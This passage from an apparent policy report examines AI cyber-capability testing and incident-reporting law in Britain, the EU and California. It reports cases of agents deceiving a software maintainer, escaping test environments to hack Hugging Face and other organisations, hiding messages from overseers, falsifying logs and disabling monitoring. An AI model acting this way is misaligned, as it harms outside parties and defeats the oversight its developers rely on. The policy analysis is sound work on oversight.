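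The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists defences including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details. It had to obtain the administrator's password for the research section, in the scrambled form that Windows stores, and so gain control of the Windows computers there. AISI told the models only the goal and planted no weaknesses for them to find.

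AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, and AISI published the results on 1 December. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
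| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected that no public model would complete the test in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it might not always succeed. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off OpenAI's safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The software lacked the latest patches, and no security team was watching for intruders. AISI had also misconfigured the router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected servers without breaking into the outer ones first.

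The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. It is still impressive, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI also thinks better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve these results.

Because AISI published these conditions, readers can decide how much to discount the result. If it had announced only that AI could defeat a hardened network, companies might have concluded that their defences were useless.

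### What the Astra report left out

Help Net Security and Mathur describe the models' methods only in general terms. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI therefore chose partial disclosure, with too little detail for an attacker to repeat the attack.

The NCSC issued advice in response to the warning on the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He advised them to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours, and to replace or disconnect those they cannot patch or monitor. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He expected open-weight models to have similar abilities during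 2027.

Attackers also learned which model to try and roughly what a successful run costs. But AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, which attackers would have to get past to use that model.

The new techniques that the models devised during the test may be a bigger concern than the scores, because some might work against products that companies use. If they do, the makers of those products should hear about them before the public does. Help Net Security's detailed account does not mention whether AISI had anything to report to them.

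### The American choice to classify

AISI decides what to withhold from each report, whereas Executive Order 14409 classifies the American cyber benchmarks as a whole. The government uses those benchmarks to choose which models to review, so a developer who knew the threshold could aim to score just below it. AISI's results don't determine which models are reviewed, so publishing them is less risky.

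That argument supports keeping the threshold secret, but not withholding the results once a model is on sale. American hospitals and banks face the same attackers as British ones, but CAISI has apparently published no assessment of either Astra model. The most detailed government warning available to these American institutions came from Britain. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reasons to see models early, but objects to a classified threshold that outsiders cannot examine.

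### AISI's own testing incident

In July 2026, one of AISI's own tests, a hacking exercise on simulated networks, caused a hazard. The exercise involved seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents took action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs.

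In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left instructions online, which agents in later runs found and used. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

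AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 must therefore have been responsible for nine of the ten runs where agents misbehaved. That is about one in five of its 43 runs, compared with ten in 122 for all models. The other five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs. The rate for Mythos 5 may not apply elsewhere, because the agents could build on each other's work and parts of the test were badly set up. Some instructions wrongly led the agents to believe that there was no permitted way to succeed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

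This was a safety failure, although the victims would have experienced it as a security problem. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July through general monitoring of network traffic. By then, agents may have been acting against real people for up to three days. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### Publication, pause and repairs

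AISI handled its disclosure much as a responsible researcher handles a software flaw. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It then released a public summary and a longer technical report in August. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

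Other testers could learn from this account, since giving agents internet access had been common. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own incidents that summer. AISI also based research on its mistake. The September study of GPT-6 Astra examined the same kind of attack in simulations, and in October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With support from the NCSC, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The pause was sensible, but it reduced AISI's most important cyber testing for about two months while companies continued to release more capable models.

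The Astra tests in November ran without internet access, so the router mistake affected only the result. AISI had also promised extra checks on its test setups, but these did not catch the mistake.

### The loss of early access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a group of approved American organisations, but AISI did not get it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

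AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also said that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Bloomberg reported in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that Anthropic had not explained its decision to the institute. AISI may therefore have been unable to give Parliament the reason.

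A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* recounts. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more partners at home and abroad access to Mythos 5.1, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story.

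A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, US agencies must have finished this process for GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it, or the policy had exceptions.

The American position makes some sense, because a head start helps defenders and each additional group with access makes a leak slightly more likely. But the press reports mention no time limit, so AISI would have had to wait as long as the US review lasted.

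### A safety tester without the model

Because of the request, the NCSC and AISI had to advise British hospitals without having seen Mythos 5.1. US agencies could test the model but were not responsible for protecting those hospitals. The immediate danger to Britain was limited, because only approved American organisations could use the model.

A delay covering more models would have done more damage. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI can test a model after its public release like any other customer, but it then cannot warn the developer before launch or switch off the safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model besides Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear how far the request affected these launches.

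Americans could have lost information as well, because ONCD's restrictions on AISI's testing also limited what AISI could tell the public. While CAISI's assessments were halted, AISI was the main government source of public findings about American models.

### Access since October

Britain successfully lobbied for the decision to be reversed. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November is firmer evidence that cooperation with OpenAI had resumed.

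Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report of the request and the *Telegraph*'s report of the reversal on 11 October. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since at least 1 September.

Narayan did not promise that the access would last. He said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on early access, for example by helping British companies that test AI and by researching ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. That would make AISI more resilient, but the NCSC would not learn from this work what the next American model can do.

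Parliament could require companies that sell AI models in Britain to let AISI test the models first. This would protect AISI against a developer that lost interest in cooperating. It would work less well against the US government, which showed in June that it was willing to use export controls to keep foreigners from using a model. A company facing conflicting requirements from the two governments might have to delay its British launch.

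The government's current plans are more modest. Narayan said it would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, including near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Officials would then be more likely to learn of a dangerous model after something had gone wrong, but AISI would still need permission to test it beforehand.

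## Confidential reports and public summaries under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator a legal right to information, whereas AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU must explain those models' risks to the AI Office, a civilian body within the European Commission, the EU's executive. The public gets a shorter account without the sensitive details.

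The Act therefore puts into law something like the two versions of an audit report that Brundage and colleagues propose. The Act's first difficult test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations.

### The duties on developers

The Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office therefore oversees the risks of both accidents and attacks, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does.

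Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce those risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission can now demand documents, examine models itself and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

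Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Commission's guidance had called for more staff and such a channel. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended a safety unit of 100 people. They also warned that following developments at the frontier of AI was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, because its staff constantly had urgent deadlines.

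### What the AI Office receives

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

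Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a company first writes a framework, which is its general plan for assessing and limiting risks. The AI Office gets access to the unredacted text within five business days of the company approving it. The company then writes a report on each model, which must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how the company has used it;
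- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all test results relevant to the risks, with the methods and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the safeguards against accidents, misuse and theft;
- any available reports from outside testers, or an explanation if the company used none;
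- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random examples are especially useful because the company cannot pick only flattering ones, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials with this much detail could interpret many of the biology tests that Epoch AI found outsiders could not interpret.

Some of this material clearly needs protection. For example, a company must say which attackers its security can withstand, and publishing this would help the attackers it has not prepared for. The Code expects companies to plan for insiders and for criminal groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Companies must plan for foreign intelligence services only if they expect an attack from them.

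The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office does not approve a model before release. The Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the report up to 15 business days late. The company must send an interim version without delay, but that version only has to justify the risks and describe important changes in them. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees the full test results.

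The Code also lets a company redact the model report where national security law requires it. These redactions could cover American secrets, such as results from the classified cyber benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. Anthropic has little to report about nuclear weapons even without redactions, because it never sees the detailed results. The AI Office may therefore know least about the hazards that the United States considers most sensitive.

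### What the public receives

Companies that sign the Code must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Each model summary must describe, in general terms, the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove details if publishing them would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary if the model meets the Code's test for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

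Removing details that would weaken a safeguard is easy to defend. The commercial exception is riskier, because a company could use it to hide an embarrassing result that would not help an attacker. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report and object. But the Code sets out duties only for companies, so it does not require officials to tell the public whether a summary is fair. It also sets no deadline for publishing the summary.

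Companies' published frameworks do not inspire much confidence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. The criteria are demanding for a young industry and scoring involved judgement, but the main weakness is vague wording, which does not depend on the exact scores. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether they kept their word. If the unredacted frameworks are equally vague, the AI Office will have the same difficulty.

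### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm that the model caused, directly or indirectly:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

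The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report on the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadline for reporting a cyberattack is shorter than for a death, perhaps because an attack can spread before officials learn of it.

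Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. A company must include any related pattern of near misses when it reports a serious incident, and a near miss may also require it to update the model report. If an agent tried to break out of a test environment and failed, the AI Office might hear about it weeks later or not at all. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, so companies have some discretion over reporting even when an attack succeeds.

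The Code does not require companies to publish incident reports.

### The confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to keep the information they obtain confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's introductory text, lists the interests this protects:

- intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information;
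- the effective enforcement of the Act;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Article 78 therefore protects both a company's profits and the public's security. If a refusal to publish cited only that article, outsiders would not know whether publication might help an attacker or merely a competitor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's flood redactions left outsiders with a similar problem.

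Article 78 allows the Commission and national authorities to issue warnings but does not require them to. The AI Office could, for example, tell hospitals to stop using a model for a particular task without releasing the developer's report.

### Military and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. It also does not affect EU countries' powers over national security. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* justifies the defence exclusion on the grounds that public international law is the more suitable framework.

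The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a developer that sells a model to the public cannot avoid its duties by also selling the model to an army. But the AI Office has no authority over a system built only for an intelligence agency. Oversight of that system falls to the defence ministry, courts and parliament of the agency's country, and these institutions may have no AI testers. International law restricts what armies may do but provides no regulator to receive reports of faulty software.

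*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis published by Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act's national security exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security. A system that helps police look for terrorists could plausibly fall under either. A court may eventually narrow the exclusion, but until then governments have an incentive to classify such systems as national security to avoid the Act.

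### Research and testing before release

Article 2(6) of the Act excludes AI that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads this exclusion narrowly, comparing it with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means small-scale work under controlled conditions. On that reading, the exclusion would probably cover a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception in a laboratory, but it would not cover a commercial model that also speeds up the company's research.

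Article 2(8) is more important for safety tests, because it excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or a system into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends when the company starts using the AI internally, for example to write its own software. Recital 97 gives him some support, because it treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

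The same recital also supports the other side, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

The answer matters because companies often have their best models months before the public does. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and according to a METR report that Pistillo cites, internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. While an exclusion applies, the company has to supervise itself. AISI and CAISI may also test the model, but they answer to other governments and have no duty to warn Europeans.

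Despite the exclusions, the Code's signatories agree to assess risks during development and to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking voluntary promises that go beyond it.

### Working with cybersecurity agencies

Under Recital 78 of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission should cooperate with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that ENISA also has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, a group of outside advisers on the Act. A separate Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises on advanced models.

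These arrangements provide advice but do not guarantee that warnings arrive quickly. Under the Code, incident reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to the national authorities that enforce the Act, which may not be the national cybersecurity agencies. The Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to report exploited flaws to ENISA and national response teams. If an AI agent attacked a company through an unknown flaw, the AI Office might receive a report about the agent while ENISA received one about the flaw, and the Code sets no deadline for them to share this information.

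In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or its digital policy department would use it. A spokesman gave no details when asked how the Commission would keep that access secure.

Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about Mythos but had not offered access to it. It also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission said it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Those powers would give it an advantage over AISI, although US export controls could still block access, as they did for all foreigners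 in June.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic have to report?

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's broke into three other organisations. Officials told Reuters that both developers informed the European Commission of the incidents before the public knew. The Commission therefore received confidential notice, although it is unclear how much earlier or in how much detail.

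Both companies had signed the Code, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A successful attack on another company seems to qualify. But the Code's criteria are loose, and Anthropic's agents had used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords, so Anthropic could argue that at least some of its incidents were not serious. The officials' remarks did not settle whether either company had a legal duty to report or had met the deadline.

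Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applied at all, arguing that it covers models on the market but not models still in testing. The wording of Article 2(8) supports them. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

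The official's reading makes practical sense, because the reason for leaving a laboratory alone disappears once an experiment damages someone outside it. It fits the text less well. Article 2(8) turns on whether the developer had released the model, and an escape is not a release. The Commission has at least three other arguments:

- Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. The companies could reply that they had intended only a simulation.
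- The incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, an argument that people familiar with the matter described to Bloomberg. Article 55 covers risks that arise from developing a model.
- Article 2(8) would not apply to a model that was already on sale, or, on Pistillo's reading, already in internal use.

The last argument seems the most promising, but it depends on which models were involved and what the companies were doing with them at the time. Even if the companies had broken the rules, they might contest a fine because the incidents happened before the Commission could enforce the duties.

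### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests were about copyright. In the safety requests, the Commission asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release.

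The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its safety requests. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, later said there were about ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission had also sent them guidance on how outside testers should evaluate a model.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been involving the escaped agents, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. These were basic questions to ask roughly three months after the first briefings. The early briefings may have left out a lot, or the Commission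 may simply have wanted formal answers, since a company risks a fine if it gives false or incomplete information.

The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 4 December 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that day that it planned to open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Some earlier headlines had called these requests an investigation.

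Much of what the public knows about the inquiries comes from interviews and anonymous sources, while the replies remain confidential. Secrecy is reasonable while officials decide whether to bring a case, and some replies may describe weaknesses that attackers could still use. But the Commission could publish the number of incidents and say whether any European organisations were affected, once it had warned them. If the Commission decides that the research exclusion applies, the AI Office will know about a serious hazard but have no power to address it until the developer releases the model.

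## California's incident law and the Hugging Face break-in

On 10 August 2026, 20 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, a California official told a legislative hearing that the incident fell below the state law's threshold for a report. The European Commission had still not decided by early December whether the AI Act applied to the escaped agents.

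The official was applying Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Like the EU's Code of Practice, it provides for separate accounts of a model's risks for the public and the government.

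### Published frameworks and permitted redactions

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Its strictest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws.

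A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. If the developer changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

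The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
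- evading the control of its developer or user.

A company may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53's duty to explain redactions improves on the EU's confidentiality rule. But unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 does not require companies to send the unredacted framework to the government. A California official who doubted a redaction would have to ask for the original.

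A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for.

### Confidential reports to the emergency services office

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
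2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose usual work is preparing for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

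Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. California's rule is clearer than the EU's AI Act, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal models. But the office gets only a summary, and the developer carries out the assessment itself.

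Californians cannot obtain any of these documents through a public records request. The legislature explained that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a new report confidential, since the company may still be fixing the weakness. But the exemption has no end date, and those risks are a poor reason to keep the whole report confidential forever.

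The office can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after "strongly" considering the risks to security and trade secrets. From 2027 it must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because so few companies build frontier models, a description of an unusual incident might identify the developer, which could lead the office to publish little more than totals.

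SB 53 lets the office review a report and pass it on, but does not give the office power to stop a dangerous test or order a repair.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had put them in an isolated test environment and, to measure their full ability, had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers.

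The agents escaped the test environment onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. About 700 agents took part.

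Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Some governments received confidential notice. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, and it briefed the European Commission before the public knew.

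In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent report. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or repairs had worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it reveals little about what OpenAI knew beforehand.

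### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. It found three, in which its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It disclosed them on 30 July, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*.

Anthropic's agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment. The company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about whether the environment had internet access, so it was online even though the models' instructions said it was not. Samaa TV's *Anthropic reveals three AI security incidents during internal evaluations* reports that the models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 saw signs that it was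 on the real internet but decided it was still in a simulation. An unnamed research model stopped once it concluded that its targets were real.

None of the three organisations had noticed the intrusions, so a reporting system that relied on victims would have missed all of them.

Meta later said its AI systems had also hacked into places they should not have. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real web forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use, and the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

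TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes several cases in which victims waited a long time to learn what had happened. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and this went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government system after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The article's author helped found a security company that could gain from concern about such incidents, but the delays can be calculated from the dates.

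### Did the break-in meet the threshold?

The official at the August hearing was Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the emergency office's homeland security division. He said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Set against the four definitions, the result looks like this:

| Kind of incident | What the break-in had in common with it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Agents entered a company's systems without permission | Any known death or injury; the agents were looking for test answers, not weights |
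| Catastrophic risk that materialises | An autonomous cyberattack, and a model evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Any known death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents falsified activity logs and got around controls | Perhaps nothing, depending on the meaning of "materially increased" risk |

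Snow was clearly right about the first and third kinds, which require somebody to be hurt. The second is slightly more arguable. The definition of a catastrophic risk includes the scale of the harm, so it is hard to see how such a risk can materialise in an incident that causes far less harm than that. A lawyer could still argue that an autonomous cyberattack is the sort of conduct that creates a catastrophic risk, so any harm from one counts.

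The fourth kind is a much closer fit because it does not require any harm. Its definition is the only one with an exception for tests, and the exception covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED therefore overstated the exception when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The company could reply that it had asked for "advanced exploitation" and should have expected the models to attack anything that blocked them. But falsifying logs is a different behaviour from attacking a test target, so the exception probably does not apply.

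The harder condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to get test answers, and they caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But hundreds of them worked together against an outside company, and OpenAI did not realise it until the victim got in touch. If a later model did the same to a hospital network or power grid, the harm could be very large. The law does not define how large an increase must be to count as material, and an official who wanted a report could have made a reasonable case for one.

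Snow may not have had the facts for that case, because the independent report on the falsified logs came out more than two weeks after he spoke. The 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, so OpenAI might have owed a report later even if it owed none in July. The records exemption means the public has no right to see whether OpenAI filed one.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." This is true, but it does not answer the question about deception.

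A later event fits the fourth definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents were doing ordinary work at the time, the exception for tests could not apply. Meeting the definition would still require showing that the agents had used deception and that the catastrophic risk had risen.

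Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Ordinary residents have little chance of knowing if a committee chair cannot tell. The first yearly report may not help them much, because under the office's reading of the law, it could leave out the Hugging Face break-in and still be accurate.

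### Attempts to widen the law

OpenAI called for a stricter law on 21 August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or reading confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity during development. The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

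A duty to monitor would address a weakness in SB 53. The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI learned of its incident from the victim, and Anthropic found its incidents only because it went back through its records.

The proposal may also suit OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said that the cost of monitoring could be a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller ones, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. This advantage would be smaller than he suggests if the duty applied only to companies that train models above SB 53's computing threshold, since few small companies can afford to train such models.

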